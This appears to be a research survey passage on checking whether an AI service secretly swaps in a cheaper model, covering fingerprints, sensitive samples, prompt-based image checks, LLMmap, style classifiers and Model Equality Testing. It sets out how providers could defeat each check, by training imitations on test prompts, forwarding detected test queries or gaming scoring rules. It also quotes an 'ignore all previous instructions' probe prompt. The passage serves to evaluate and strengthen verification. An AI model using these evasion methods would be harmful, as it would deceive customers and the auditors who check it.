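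The fingerprint separates models well when nobody is trying to forge it. On CIFAR-10, *IPGuard* tested 50 networks with the same architecture and training data as the claimed model but different random starting weights, and they matched at most 9% of the points. Networks with other architectures matched at most 3%, and on ImageNet no unrelated network matched more than 1%. Fine-tuned copies of the claimed model matched every point, and the most heavily pruned copy on CIFAR-10 still matched 71%. Any threshold between 9% and 71% would have separated the copies from the other networks.

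These results are better than those for frontier stitching, and ordinary hardening should not help a model pass. The expected label is whatever the claimed model outputs, which is often wrong, so a model trained to give correct labels would tend to match fewer expected labels. To pass, the provider has to learn the claimed model's particular answers.

If the provider has the 100 points, this is the same task as re-embedding a backdoor, and there is no reason to expect it to be harder. Cao and colleagues consider only a thief who wants to avoid a match. They foresee an arms race in which the thief moves the stolen model's boundary, for instance by distillation (training a new model to reproduce another's answers). They leave theoretical guarantees to future work, and they don't discuss an attacker who moves an unrelated model's boundary towards that of the claimed model.

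A provider that has the claimed model's weights can also run the search and make as many boundary points as it likes. Finding 100 points took 38 seconds on CIFAR-10 and about two hours on ImageNet. It is an open question for *IPGuard* whether training a counterfeit model on these points would help it with points it has not seen, but researchers have tested something similar on another fingerprint.

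### Tests for any change to the model

Some checks aim to detect even slight alterations, so they also catch the compressed copies that the previous methods accept. The method in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, by He, Zhang and Lee, was designed to catch dishonest providers. A customer uploads a model to a cloud company, which may secretly replace it with a simpler or compressed one to save money.

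If the provider changes the weights W by a small amount Δw, the model's output f on an input x changes by roughly (∂f/∂W) · Δw. The customer doesn't know Δw, so He and colleagues look for inputs that make ∂f/∂W as large as possible. They start from a natural image and adjust it step by step, keeping it close to the original so that the provider won't notice it. A weight has no effect on the output if the neuron it feeds is inactive, so they choose a handful of these inputs that together activate as many neurons as possible.

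The customer rejects the model if any answer differs from the recorded one. With fewer than ten samples and only the top label from each answer, this check caught more than 99.95% of the alterations tested. An unaltered model always passes.

The derivation assumes that Δw is chosen without regard to the test, but a provider that knows the samples can choose Δw based on them. Ten samples with ten output scores each give 100 equations of the form (∂f/∂W) · Δw = 0, while even one of the small digit classifiers in Le Merrer and colleagues' experiments has 669,706 weights. The provider can therefore change the weights in a vast number of ways without changing the recorded answers, at least for small changes. The sensitivity argument also doesn't apply to a model with a different architecture, because Δw is then undefined.

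In the PublicCheck experiment described earlier, the provider trained on the samples, and its compressed classifier passed the check on more than 80% of them. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Integrity Fingerprinting of DNN with Double Black-box Design and Verification*, say that the classifier had learned what sensitive samples look like in general. This suggests that the test used newly made samples. If so, a fresh test offers little protection against a provider that can study enough examples made in the same way.

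The 80% is a rate per sample, so a test that allows no mismatches across several samples is harder to pass. If a model had an independent 80% chance of getting the right answer on each sample, it would pass such a test of ten samples about 11% of the time. A provider that knew the exact ten samples could train on them and should do much better.

Wang and colleagues report that their method, PublicCheck, withstood the same attack. It uses a generative model to change one feature of a picture, such as the thickness of a handwritten digit, until the classifier's answer flips, and then draws random variations around that point. They gave between 10 and 2,000 of these samples per class to an attacker who was training a compressed copy of the claimed model. They say that new samples still detected the copy as well as before, but give no figures. They attribute the result to the randomness of the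 samples, which spreads them over many parts of the decision boundary. This is promising for tests that change every time, but a provider that substitutes an unrelated model has a different task from this attacker's.

In *DeepAuth*, Lao, Zhao and colleagues combine this kind of sensitivity with a planted mark. They make adversarial examples that lie very near the boundary but far from normal data, then retrain the model to give some of them their original labels, a step they compare to adversarial training. To keep the boundary from moving far, they also train on the images just before and just after each example in the search that produced it, with their labels unchanged. The resulting signature is meant to break if someone backdoors, fine-tunes or prunes the model.

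The experiments in *DeepAuth* also suggest that it is easy to attach a signature to a model. Lao and colleagues tried to give each of 1,024 versions of a classifier a different signature. They succeeded every time on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and at least 99.8% of the time on CIFAR-10. On average, about 98% of the CIFAR-10 classifier's ordinary answers stayed the same. The answers that make up a signature are therefore only loosely connected to the rest of the model's behaviour. Lao and colleagues say a forged signature is extremely unlikely to match the real one. This is true if the attacker has to guess, as theirs does, because it has the protected model but does not know the signature or the test inputs. But a provider under test receives those inputs as requests.

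### Prompts that only one image model misreads

Text-to-image models need a different kind of test, because they return a picture instead of a label and give a different picture each time. *VerifyPrompt* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses model substitution, such as a platform that sells DALL-E 3 but runs the cheaper Stable Diffusion v1.4.

They add five characters to the end of a plain prompt such as "A photo of a cat". With the right characters, the claimed model draws something else, in one case an excavator, while other models ignore the addition and draw a cat. The difficulty is that a suffix that misleads one model often misleads others too. Guo and colleagues found that this happens less when the characters have their effect in combination, and would do little separately. They therefore search for a suffix that minimises

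0.8 × (similarity of the picture to the plain prompt) − 0.2 × (interaction between the added characters).

CLIP, a model that compares images with text, measures the similarity. The search is a form of reinforcement learning that used up to 300 queries and doesn't require access to the model's weights. Without the interaction term, accuracy was between 56% and 74%.

The verifier runs the prompt many times on the genuine model and records the mean and standard deviation of the similarity score. A suspected service passes if its mean score is within three standard deviations of the genuine model's mean.

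| Claimed model | Accuracy in the main comparison | Accuracy in the comparison of search methods |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 93.12% | 90.08% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 90.08% | 88.90% |
| Hunyuan DiT v1.2 | 98.17% | 87.63% |
| DALL-E 3 | 92.42% | 89.45% |

The headline range of about 90% to 98% depends on a doubtful result for Hunyuan DiT. The second experiment gives a figure ten points lower for the same method. The main comparison also lists an F1 score of 98.45% for this model, but precision and recall of only about 96% each. F1 is an average of precision and recall, so it cannot be higher than both, and at least one of these figures must be wrong. An accuracy of around 90% is a safer estimate for all four models.

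Guo and colleagues leave fine-tuning out of their main threat model because a platform cannot fine-tune a closed model such as DALL-E 3 and would gain little by replacing an open model with a fine-tuned version of it. These are reasonable points about fine-tuning the claimed model, but a dishonest provider would fine-tune the substitute. In the paper's example, the substitute is Stable Diffusion v1.4, whose weights anyone can download. The provider could collect known test prompts, generate images for them with the real DALL-E 3, and train Stable Diffusion to produce similar ones.

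The scoring rule makes forgery even easier. It measures only how little the picture resembles the plain prompt, so the counterfeit doesn't have to produce an excavator, and any subject with a similar score is enough.

In the paper's only fine-tuning experiment, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2.1 on DiffusionDB, a general collection of prompts and images, and checked whether the test could tell the result from the original. It did so with 72.6% accuracy after 3,000 training steps and 93.26% after 10,000, which shows that ordinary training gradually breaks a match. The researchers did not report training a substitute on test prompts to create a match.

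A provider may be able to defeat the check without any training. Guo and colleagues also tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. The filter caught all ten of their test prompts and wrongly flagged one of ten ordinary prompts. A provider could use it to spot the strange suffix and forward the request to the genuine model. If the provider already knew the prompt, it could instead ask its cheap model for an excavator.

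### Prompts on the edge between two pictures

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*, look for prompts that make the claimed model draw sometimes one object and sometimes another. An image model turns a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They moved gradually from the embedding of a corgi to that of a bagel and had five models draw ten pictures at each step. Stable Diffusion v2.1 gave a mix of corgis and bagels from 35% to 65% of the way along, and Dreamlike Photoreal, another open model, did so from 60% to 75%. These zones are less distinctive than the paper suggests, because all five models' zones overlap between 60% and 65%. A useful prompt has to fall where only the claimed model gives mixed results.

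Boundary-aware Prompt Optimization finds such a prompt in three stages and needs the claimed model's weights, so the owner has to run it. The owner first adds a suffix to a plain prompt and changes the suffix step by step until the model draws something different. The prompts from just before and just after this change lie on opposite sides of the boundary. The owner then repeatedly halves the distance between their embeddings to find a point very close to the boundary. Finally, the owner adjusts the suffix again so that the prompt's embedding is as close as possible to that point.

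The verifier asks the service for ten pictures and another AI model judges how many depart from the plain prompt. If r is that share, the consistency score is

C = |2r − 1|.

A model that always draws the same thing scores 1, and a model that splits evenly scores 0. The service passes if its score is no higher than the one the owner measured on the claimed model.

Average accuracy over five open models was 96%. An earlier version of VerifyPrompt scored 60% in the same comparison, though it did better on Stable Diffusion v2.1. The sample is very small, as the reported figures are consistent with one mistake in 25 decisions, five per claimed model. The check may also fail honest providers more often than it did in these results. Suppose the claimed model really does split evenly, and the owner measured a score of 0.2. On ten new pictures, the same model would score 0.2 or less only about 66%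 of the time.

The rule is also easy to exploit. It sets only an upper limit on consistency, so a counterfeit model can never fail for being too inconsistent. Without any training, a provider that knows the prompt can have its cheap model alternate between drawing a corgi and a bagel. Five of the ten pictures will then depart from the plain prompt, the score will be 0, and the service will pass regardless of what the owner measured.

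A provider can also get the prompt easily by posing as a user, since the owner picks the best of ten candidates and gives that single prompt to users. The main text reports no test of a fine-tuned substitute or of a provider that knows the prompt. The accuracy figures for both text-to-image methods therefore apply only to platforms that swap models without trying to hide it. Many platforms today may fit that description, but the figures don't measure the forgery success rate of a platform that prepares for the check.

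### A theorem about watermarks and defences

A general result might settle whether training can always defeat this kind of test. The closest candidate is *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024), which proves that every learnable classification task allows at least one of a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. This does not show that some tasks have watermarks no provider can forge, because the paper's definition of a watermark concerns a different contest from a provider's attempt to forge one.

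The contest has two players, Alice and Bob, and the task is to give each input one of two labels. The error ε is the share of ordinary inputs that a good model may get wrong. Each player is a circuit, a fixed network of logical operations, and the circuit's size measures how much computing the player can do.

For a watermark, Alice trains a model with error at most ε and prepares a set of queries. Bob receives the model and the queries, and returns labels. The scheme must meet these conditions:

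- Some player as large as Alice, such as one that trained its own model honestly, can answer the queries with error at most 2ε.
- Every Bob within the size limit gets more than 2ε of the queries wrong, even with the marked model in hand.
- No Bob within the limit can reliably tell the queries from ordinary inputs.

So the mark consists of mistakes, and Bob tries to remove it by answering correctly. In an adversarial defence, Bob supplies the model and Alice attacks it. Bob succeeds if his model's error on her queries is at most 7ε or if he detects that they are an attack, provided he doesn't also flag ordinary inputs. In a transferable attack, Alice sends queries that look ordinary but that any Bob no larger than Alice gets wrong, whatever model he trains.

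Let S be a circuit size large enough to learn the task to error ε. By the theorem, at least one row of this table holds.

| What exists | Alice's size | Bob's size |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | S | smaller than √S / log S |
| Adversarial defence | smaller than √S / log S | about S |
| Transferable attack | S | S |

"Smaller" here means growing more slowly than √S / log S as the task gets larger. The proof treats watermarking as a zero-sum game, which has a best strategy for each side and a fixed value. If the value is in Bob's favour, his strategy for removing watermarks becomes a defence. If it is in Alice's favour, her queries work either as a watermark or as a transferable attack.

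If S were a trillion, √S / log S would be about 25,000, so the watermark is secure only against opponents with a minute fraction of the computing power needed to learn the task. The limit has to be below S because, under the first condition, some player of Alice's size can answer correctly. A provider that can train a decent model of its own normally has far more computing power than the limit allows.

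The more basic problem is that a dishonest provider has the opposite aim to Bob's and wants its model to give the same answers as the marked model, including the mistakes. None of the conditions prevents this, and neither does the bound on Bob's error, since a forger is willing to accept those mistakes. The theorem therefore neither establishes nor rules out resistance to counterfeiting. It addresses theft, as does the unforgeability proof of Adi and colleagues.

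Two parts of the framework are relevant to providers. The third condition would make it hard to pick test queries out of ordinary traffic. A secret test depends on this, but the condition binds only providers below the size limit.

The adversarial defence matters for tests like frontier stitching, where the expected answers are correct labels. A provider with such a defence either answers most of the queries correctly, which helps it pass, or recognises them as a test and can forward them to the claimed model. Głuch and colleagues show that a defence exists for every task of bounded VC dimension, even against attackers with unlimited computing power. VC dimension measures how varied the possible labelling rules are. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. The defender's size grows only polynomially with that number and with 1/ε. They also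 construct tasks of bounded VC dimension that have a watermark secure against opponents too small to learn the task. A proof that a task allows a watermark therefore does not rule out a defence that a larger provider could use to pass a test of correct answers.

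## Checking a language model's answers when a cheaper model is trained to imitate them

A language model answers in free text and may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a verifier has to judge whether a set of answers resembles the claimed model's rather than count matching labels. Three existing checks do this without a watermark. LLMmap sends prompts that different models answer in distinctive ways, a style classifier identifies a model by its wording and formatting, and Model Equality Testing compares a sample of answers with a sample from a trusted copy of the claimed model.

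All three checks depend on patterns in a model's answers that a cheaper model can learn. In June 2026, Zhang, Li and Wang tested this directly in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*. They trained small models to imitate larger ones and measured how often the imitations passed each check. Their attack, GhostPrint, worked well against LLMmap when both models came from the same family, and less well against the other two checks.

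### Questions that reveal a model's identity

The audit of shadow APIs used LLMmap to identify resellers' models. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) designed LLMmap for security testers who want to know which model runs inside an application. They collected about 50 candidate prompts and kept the eight that worked best together. These include a question about the model's data cutoff date, a request for instructions to build a bomb, and a greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish. Another prompt starts with a string of symbols and an order to ignore all previous instructions, followed by a question about who created the model.

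The answers don't have to be true. Models often invent the size of their training data, and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, identified itself as GPT-4. What matters is that each model tends to give the same kind of answer, right or wrong. The check has four steps:

1. The verifier sends the eight questions and records the answers.
2. An existing language model turns each question and each answer into an embedding.
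3. A small neural network combines the embeddings, either to name one of the models it knows or to produce a signature of 384 numbers.
4. If the verifier uses signatures, it looks for the closest match in a database of known models.

Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on 42 models, each running under 75 combinations of hidden instructions, sampling settings and surrounding software. The network identified the right model 95.3% of the time on combinations left out of its training data. The signature version was right about 81% of the time for models missing from its training data, so a verifier can add a new model to the database without retraining.

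LLMmap is less accurate at distinguishing closely related models. Its worst result was for Llama 3 70B, which it often confused with a fine-tuned version of the same model. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a harder test, where LLMmap was used to identify the parent models of 22 derived models. It ranked the correct parent first in 5 cases and among the top three in 11.

Fine-tuning can change a model's fingerprint substantially. Pasquini and colleagues found a version of Llama 3.1 whose answers, after fine-tuning on medical data, described it as an assistant developed by OpenAI. That training had another purpose, so a provider that deliberately trains a model to change its apparent maker should be able to change the fingerprint even more.

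Pasquini and colleagues conclude that nobody is likely to find a practical way to fully hide a model's fingerprint while keeping the model useful, because every answer reveals something about the model. They consider an application owner who wants to conceal the model's identity whatever question is asked. A dishonest provider has an easier task, since it only needs to change the answers that the verifier scores.

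### Recognising a model by its style

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which model wrote a text. They trained it on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on another 1,000 from each. With five chat models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

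Much of the signal comes from word choice. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy after the researchers shuffled the words in every answer, and 91.4% after another model paraphrased the answers. It could barely distinguish answers that one model produced with different sampling methods, so unusual sampling settings would probably not make an honest provider's model look like a different one.

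Like LLMmap, the classifier is less accurate on closely related models. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, it was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained similar classifiers to tell four models from their quantised copies, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing. As with the backdoor checks, a quantised copy would pass without any forgery.

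Sun and colleagues also produced early evidence that imitation defeats the check, although they were studying synthetic training data, not fraud. They fine-tuned a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and the accuracy of a classifier separating the two fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. They then fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. A model evidently picks up the style of the text it trains on, and a provider can buy as much of the claimed model's text as it needs to train an imitation.

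### Comparing two samples of answers

Model Equality Testing doesn't look for any particular habit. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the check as a standard statistical problem, which is to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. The verifier chooses some prompts and collects several completions of each, both from the API and from a trusted copy of the claimed model with the same settings. It scores the similarity of two completions by counting the positions at which they have the same token, and then computes

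D = (average similarity of two trusted completions) + (average similarity of two API completions) − 2 × (average similarity of one trusted and one API completion).

Suppose two trusted completions of a prompt agree at 12 positions on average, and so do two API completions. If a trusted completion and an API completion also agree at 12, then D = 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, and the samples look alike. If they agree at only 7, then D = 12 + 12 − 14 = 10.

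To judge whether a D of 10 is large, the verifier shuffles the completions between the two samples many times and recomputes D each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a D at least as large as the original. The verifier rejects the service if the p-value is below 0.05, the usual threshold, so an honest provider fails about one time in twenty.

With 25 prompts and ten completions of each, the test detected quantised and watermarked versions of a model with a median probability of 77.4%. It detected swaps between different models in every trial, except for swaps within the Llama family, which it detected about 75% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A flag means only that the answers follow a different distribution, which quantisation, a software fault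 or a swapped model could cause.

Cai and colleagues had less success with the same method. Their test detected quantised copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It worked better for larger models until the researchers mixed genuine and substituted answers. When only 20% of the answers came from the quantised copy, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

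The test needs only text from both sides, so a verifier can apply it to a closed model by buying a trusted sample from the developer. *DiFR* (2025) describes a related method, the rank-based uniformity test, which compares one API completion per prompt with about 100 from a local copy. This method also needs the local copy's token probabilities, so it cannot be used on closed models. GhostPrint's evaluation did not include the rank-based uniformity test.

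### Why a small update might be enough

Zhang, Li and Wang give a mathematical argument for when imitation should work. It concerns a single linear layer, the step at which a network multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights. W is the layer in the claimed model and W′ is the matching layer in the cheap one. The provider adds an update AB to W′, where A and B are thin matrices that are cheap to train. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take, and the thinness of A and B limits the rank of AB to some small number r. The error that remains on input x is

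Wx − (W′ + AB)x = (R − AB)x, where R = W − W′.

The provider therefore wants AB to cancel as much of R as possible.

An update of rank r cannot cancel all of the difference R between the claimed model's layer W and the cheaper model's layer W′ if W has a much higher rank. If W has rank k₁ and W′ has rank k₂, then R has rank at least k₁ − k₂. When r is smaller than that, some input of length 1 produces an error of at least σ, the smallest non-zero singular value of R. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in each independent direction.) The total squared error over all directions is at least (k₁ − k₂ − r)σ². With ranks of 1,000 and 600 and an update of rank 16, at least 384 directions remain uncorrected. A verifier who could try every input and measure the layer's output exactly would always find a difference, though σ may be so small that the difference has no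 practical effect.

Real tests use a limited range of inputs, and this helps the provider. Suppose the test inputs average to zero, and let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how much the inputs vary along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The provider can correct the layer completely along the r directions with the most variation and ignore the others. The average squared error is then at most

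‖R‖² × (λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + …),

where ‖R‖ is the largest singular value of R.

In this example, ‖R‖ = 2 and the inputs vary in only four directions. In one test, the eigenvalues are 6, 3, 0.8 and 0.2, so most of the variation lies in two directions. In the other, all four eigenvalues are 2.5. The total variation is 10 in both tests.

| Rank of the update | Error bound, eigenvalues 6, 3, 0.8, 0.2 | Error bound, eigenvalues all 2.5 |
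|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 16 | 30 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

An update of rank 2 lowers the bound by 90% for the narrow test and by half for the broad one. Zhang, Li and Wang argue that LLMmap is a narrow test because its questions cover such similar subjects. That is plausible, but they report no measured eigenvalues for it.

A simple classifier can make the provider's task even easier. Suppose the verifier's classifier receives the layer's output only through another matrix, C. The lowest worst-case error the provider can reach is then the (r + 1)th largest singular value of CᵀR. If C has rank c, this product has at most c non-zero singular values, so the error is zero whenever c is no larger than r. The classifier uses only c features of the output, and the provider's update has enough directions to correct them all. If a classifier used ten features, a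 well-chosen update of rank 16 would correct all ten, however wrong the rest of the output was.

These bounds apply only to a single linear layer. A language model has many layers with non-linear steps between them, and it then picks words partly at random. The verifier's classifier receives only those words, not the output of any layer, and errors can grow or disappear before the words are picked. The lower bound therefore doesn't prove that a small model cannot imitate a large one, because the directions in which the two models differ may have no effect on later layers. The zero-error case doesn't guarantee a successful forgery either, and its condition is hard to meet. The updates in the experiments had rank 16, while LLMmap's network works with 384 numbers at a time, and Zhang, Li and Wang don't report the rank of any classifier they tested. The theory gives a reason to expect narrow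 tests to be weaker, but only experiments can measure how much weaker.

### How often the counterfeits passed

The experiments used three families of open models. In each, a small model was passed off as a larger one: Gemma 1.1 2B as the 7B version, Qwen2 1.5B as the 7B version, and Phi-3-mini (3.8B) as Phi-3-medium (14B). B stands for billions of weights.

GhostPrint collects the larger model's answers to prompts like those used in the check, then trains the small model to reproduce them, using a low-rank update. It can also generate several answers to each prompt with the small model, select the one that an imitation of the check rates as most like the larger model's, and train the small model on the selected answers. This selection step raised the pass rate on the style classifier by 4 to 7 percentage points.

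The table gives the share of trials in which each model passed as the larger one.

| Claimed model | Check | Small model, unmodified | Counterfeit | Genuine model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | LLMmap | 12.0% | 95.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | Style classifier | 7.2% | 58.5% | 98.8% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | Model Equality Testing | 6.7% | 23.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | LLMmap | 4.0% | 76.0% | 81.0% |
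| Qwen2 7B | Style classifier | 7.4% | 71.3% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | Model Equality Testing | 33.3% | 40.0% | 96.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | LLMmap | 6.0% | 80.0% | 91.0% |
| Phi-3-medium | Style classifier | 28.8% | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| Phi-3-medium | Model Equality Testing | 43.3% | 60.0% | 96.7% |

The LLMmap results are the most damaging. The Gemma counterfeit passed slightly more often than the real Gemma 7B, and the Qwen2 counterfeit passed almost as often as the real Qwen2 7B. Repeating the test would do little to separate models with such similar rates. However, LLMmap normally combines eight answers, while each trial here used a single question, so the full test might perform better.

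The style classifier also judged one answer at a time, but here repetition does help the verifier. Suppose the verifier collects ten answers and requires at least nine to pass. If the answers are independent, the genuine Gemma 7B passes 99% of the time and the counterfeit about 4%. Phi-3 is harder to verify because the classifier often rejects the genuine model's answers, so the verifier would need about 200 answers to reduce both kinds of error to roughly 2%.

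Much of the counterfeits' success against Model Equality Testing did not depend on their training. Each trial compared ten completions of one prompt, whereas Gao and colleagues used 250 completions. With so little data, the unmodified Phi-3-mini passed 13 of 30 trials, and training raised this to 18. For Qwen2, training raised the number from 10 to 12.

The rates in the table also come from different counterfeits, because Zhang, Li and Wang trained six versions of each small model and reported the best one for each check. The Gemma version that passed LLMmap 95% of the time passed the style classifier 31.2% of the time and Model Equality Testing 13.3%. The version that did best on those two checks passed LLMmap 19% of the time.

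A provider that doesn't know which check to expect can combine several updates in one model, adding a small component that sets how much each update contributes to an answer. These combined counterfeits passed LLMmap in 77% to 86% of trials, the style classifier in 50.6% to 57.6%, and Model Equality Testing in 16.7% to 53.3%. If the three checks err independently, a combined counterfeit would pass all of them about 8% of the time for Gemma, 12% for Qwen2 and 21% for Phi-3. The genuine models would pass all three 91%, 77% and 68% of the time, respectively. Using several checks therefore catches more counterfeits, but it also fails more honest providers.

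Zhang, Li and Wang conclude that GhostPrint consistently bypasses four checks, but they report results for only three. Those results support "consistently" only for LLMmap within a model family.

### What the customer gets

The training changed how the small models sounded but did not make them more capable. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, Gemma 2B scored 10.69% before training and 8.72% afterwards, while the 7B model scored 49.58%. Across three benchmarks and three model families, no counterfeit scored more than 2.4 points below the small model it came from. A provider that already serves the small model could therefore add the training without a sudden drop in quality that would reveal the change.

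A provider may not need to train the cheaper model. Zhang, Li and Wang put five of the larger model's answers in front of every prompt as examples. This got Phi-3-mini past the style classifier 70.5% of the time, more often than GhostPrint did, but it hardly ever worked against LLMmap.

They also built a filter that sends only LLMmap's questions to the genuine model, a form of forwarding. The filter is a small network trained to tell these questions from ordinary chat prompts. With it, the Qwen2 and Phi-3 services each passed LLMmap 70% of the time, and the Gemma service 35%. The filter made no difference on the style classifier, whose test prompts are ordinary chat prompts.

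### Where the checks held up

GhostPrint did much worse against LLMmap when the two models came from different families. LLMmap never accepted Gemma 2B as Qwen2 7B, and accepted Qwen2 1.5B as Gemma 7B in 6% of trials. Many real substitutions would cross families, since a reseller will choose whichever model is cheapest.

Several findings give reason for caution about this result. A cruder trick of banning the most likely words at the start of each answer got Qwen2 1.5B accepted as Gemma 7B 15% of the time. GhostPrint's rate rose to 38% when Qwen2 1.5B was passed off as Gemma 2B, which is similar in size. The filter's results are also odd. It scored 0% in both cross-family trials, but any question it forwarded should have passed about as often as the genuine model did, which was 80% to 97% of the time. Either the filter missed every question or something else went wrong in those trials.

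The style classifier showed the opposite pattern, accepting 95.2% and 96.7% of the answers from the cross-family counterfeits, compared with 58.5% to 71.3% within families. These figures don't fit Zhang, Li and Wang's claim that imitation across families is harder because the models start with different styles and vocabularies. A more likely explanation is that a classifier separating Gemma from Qwen2 can rely on obvious differences in phrasing and layout, which are easy to copy, while one separating two sizes of the same model has to use subtler differences.

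Model Equality Testing performed best overall. With only ten completions, it rejected the Gemma counterfeit in 23 of 30 trials and Qwen2 1.5B presented as Gemma 7B in 28. Zhang, Li and Wang report that it rejected every counterfeit when given 50 prompts and 20 completions per prompt. Phi-3 may be an exception, because they also report that a combined Phi-3 counterfeit had an average p-value of 0.086 at what they call the "strong budget", and that value would count as a pass.

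They consider 1,000 completions per audit impractical for frequent use. At the most expensive endpoint in the audit by Gao and colleagues, 200 completions of up to 250 tokens cost $0.93, so 1,000 would have cost less than $5. That is affordable for an occasional audit, at least for models in that price range.

The verifier could also test the model on mathematics problems, because a small model can learn to sound like a large one more easily than it can learn to solve the same problems. Based on the benchmark scores, a few dozen questions would expose the Gemma counterfeit. The test works less well for Phi-3, where the counterfeit scored 78.01% on GSM8K and the genuine model scored 85.52%. It also fails if the provider recognises the benchmark questions and forwards them to the genuine model.

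### How far the results carry over

The models in these experiments are small and date from 2024; Zhang, Li and Wang say they lacked the computing power to test larger ones. The results could change in either direction with today's models. A stronger cheap model should be a better imitator, but the gap between a leading commercial model and a cheap substitute may be wider than the gap between two sizes of Gemma. Across the three families, the counterfeits did best against Model Equality Testing where the small model was closest to the large one in benchmark scores, though three families are only weak evidence of a pattern.

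The attack also assumes that the provider knows how the check works and what kind of prompts it uses, but not the exact prompts. Zhang, Li and Wang trained on 80% of a pool of prompts and tested on the remaining 20%. For LLMmap, the held-out prompts were probably the same few questions with different surrounding instructions. Zhang, Li and Wang defend the assumption with Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that a cryptographic system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. But that principle allows for a secret key, and a verifier could publish its method while keeping its choice of prompts secret.

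In their own experiments, counterfeits trained on LLMmap's questions passed LLMmap in 74% to 95% of trials, compared with 0% to 35% for those trained on ordinary chat prompts. The choice of training prompts mattered less for the style classifier. The best Qwen2 and Phi-3 counterfeits on that check had been trained on LLMmap's questions and had never seen the chat prompts the classifier used.

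## Keeping the test secret from the provider

The imitation attack in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* relied on knowing what kind of question each check would use, and a provider needs to know the triggers to re-embed a backdoor. A verifier can make these attacks harder by hiding the inputs it will send, the rule it will use to score the answers, or both.

Secret inputs become less effective with use, because the provider can log each one and train on it before the next test. As with backdoor triggers, this happens faster if the inputs share a pattern. A cryptographic key can generate plenty of new inputs, but the provider still sees those already sent.

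A scoring rule can stay secret through any number of queries, because the provider sees only the requests and its own answers. But if the provider can find out whether a particular answer passed, it can work out the rule by altering the answer slightly, resubmitting it and seeing whether the verdict changes. A verifier can slow this down by releasing only one overall result for many answers, but it has to give verdicts to someone to be useful.

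### Scoring an image by its secret pixels

*AuthPrint*, by Yao and Juarez, hides the scoring rule. It is a check on image generators, first released in August 2025, and it assumes that an auditor has certified a model and wants to know whether the provider still serves it. It works as follows:

1. The verifier picks a secret list of positions in the image, for example 32 of the 196,608 colour values in a picture of 256 × 256 pixels.
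2. The verifier collects a large number of images from the claimed model and trains a second network, the reconstructor, to predict the values at the secret positions.
3. Later, a user submits an image that came from the provider's service. The verifier computes the error e = (1/l) · Σ(rᵢ − fᵢ)², where l is the number of secret positions, rᵢ is a predicted value and fᵢ is the actual one.
4. The verifier accepts the image if e is below a threshold that it agreed with the provider beforehand.

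The reconstructor receives the whole image, including the secret pixels. It probably can't copy them, because it averages its features over the whole image before predicting them, so it has to learn how the claimed model's pixels depend on each other. Another generator's pixels depend on each other in slightly different ways, which raises the error. The method also assumes that the provider serves the claimed model throughout step 2. If the provider serves a cheaper model during that step, the verifier will certify the cheaper model.

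Yao and Juarez tested the method on StyleGAN2 models that generate images of faces and cats. They compared each claimed model with four substitutes that had the same architecture and differed only in the amount of training data or in how developers varied that data during training. With 32 secret positions and a threshold that accepted 95% of the claimed face model's images, the check accepted none of the substitutes' images. The test was demanding because two of the substitutes were trained on the same number of photographs as the claimed model and made pictures of similar quality.

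The results for Stable Diffusion were weaker. The claimed model was version 2.1 and the substitutes were versions 1.1 to 1.5. When every image came from one long, detailed prompt describing a Japanese café at night, the check wrongly accepted fewer than 5% of the substitutes' images. With short prompts such as "a man" or "a child" it accepted around 10%, and with varied prompts from real users it accepted more than 80%. Varied prompts produce such varied pictures that the differences between models become hard to detect.

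Lack of data explains part of the gap. The StyleGAN2 reconstructor was trained on 96 million images and the largest Stable Diffusion one on 512,000, because Stable Diffusion takes about 50 times as long to generate an image. Even so, training that one took about 240 hours on an Nvidia H200 processor. The check works best when the prompt is fixed, and Yao and Juarez point out that many businesses reuse one prompt, for product photographs or profile portraits. But this is also the easiest setting to evade, because a provider could recognise the fixed prompt and use the genuine model whenever it appears.

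The check rejected almost all images from a StyleGAN2 model compressed by removing 62.5% of its weights. But it often accepted images from a copy compressed by rounding its weights to six bits, even though the rounding had clearly damaged image quality.

### Trying to forge the secret pixels

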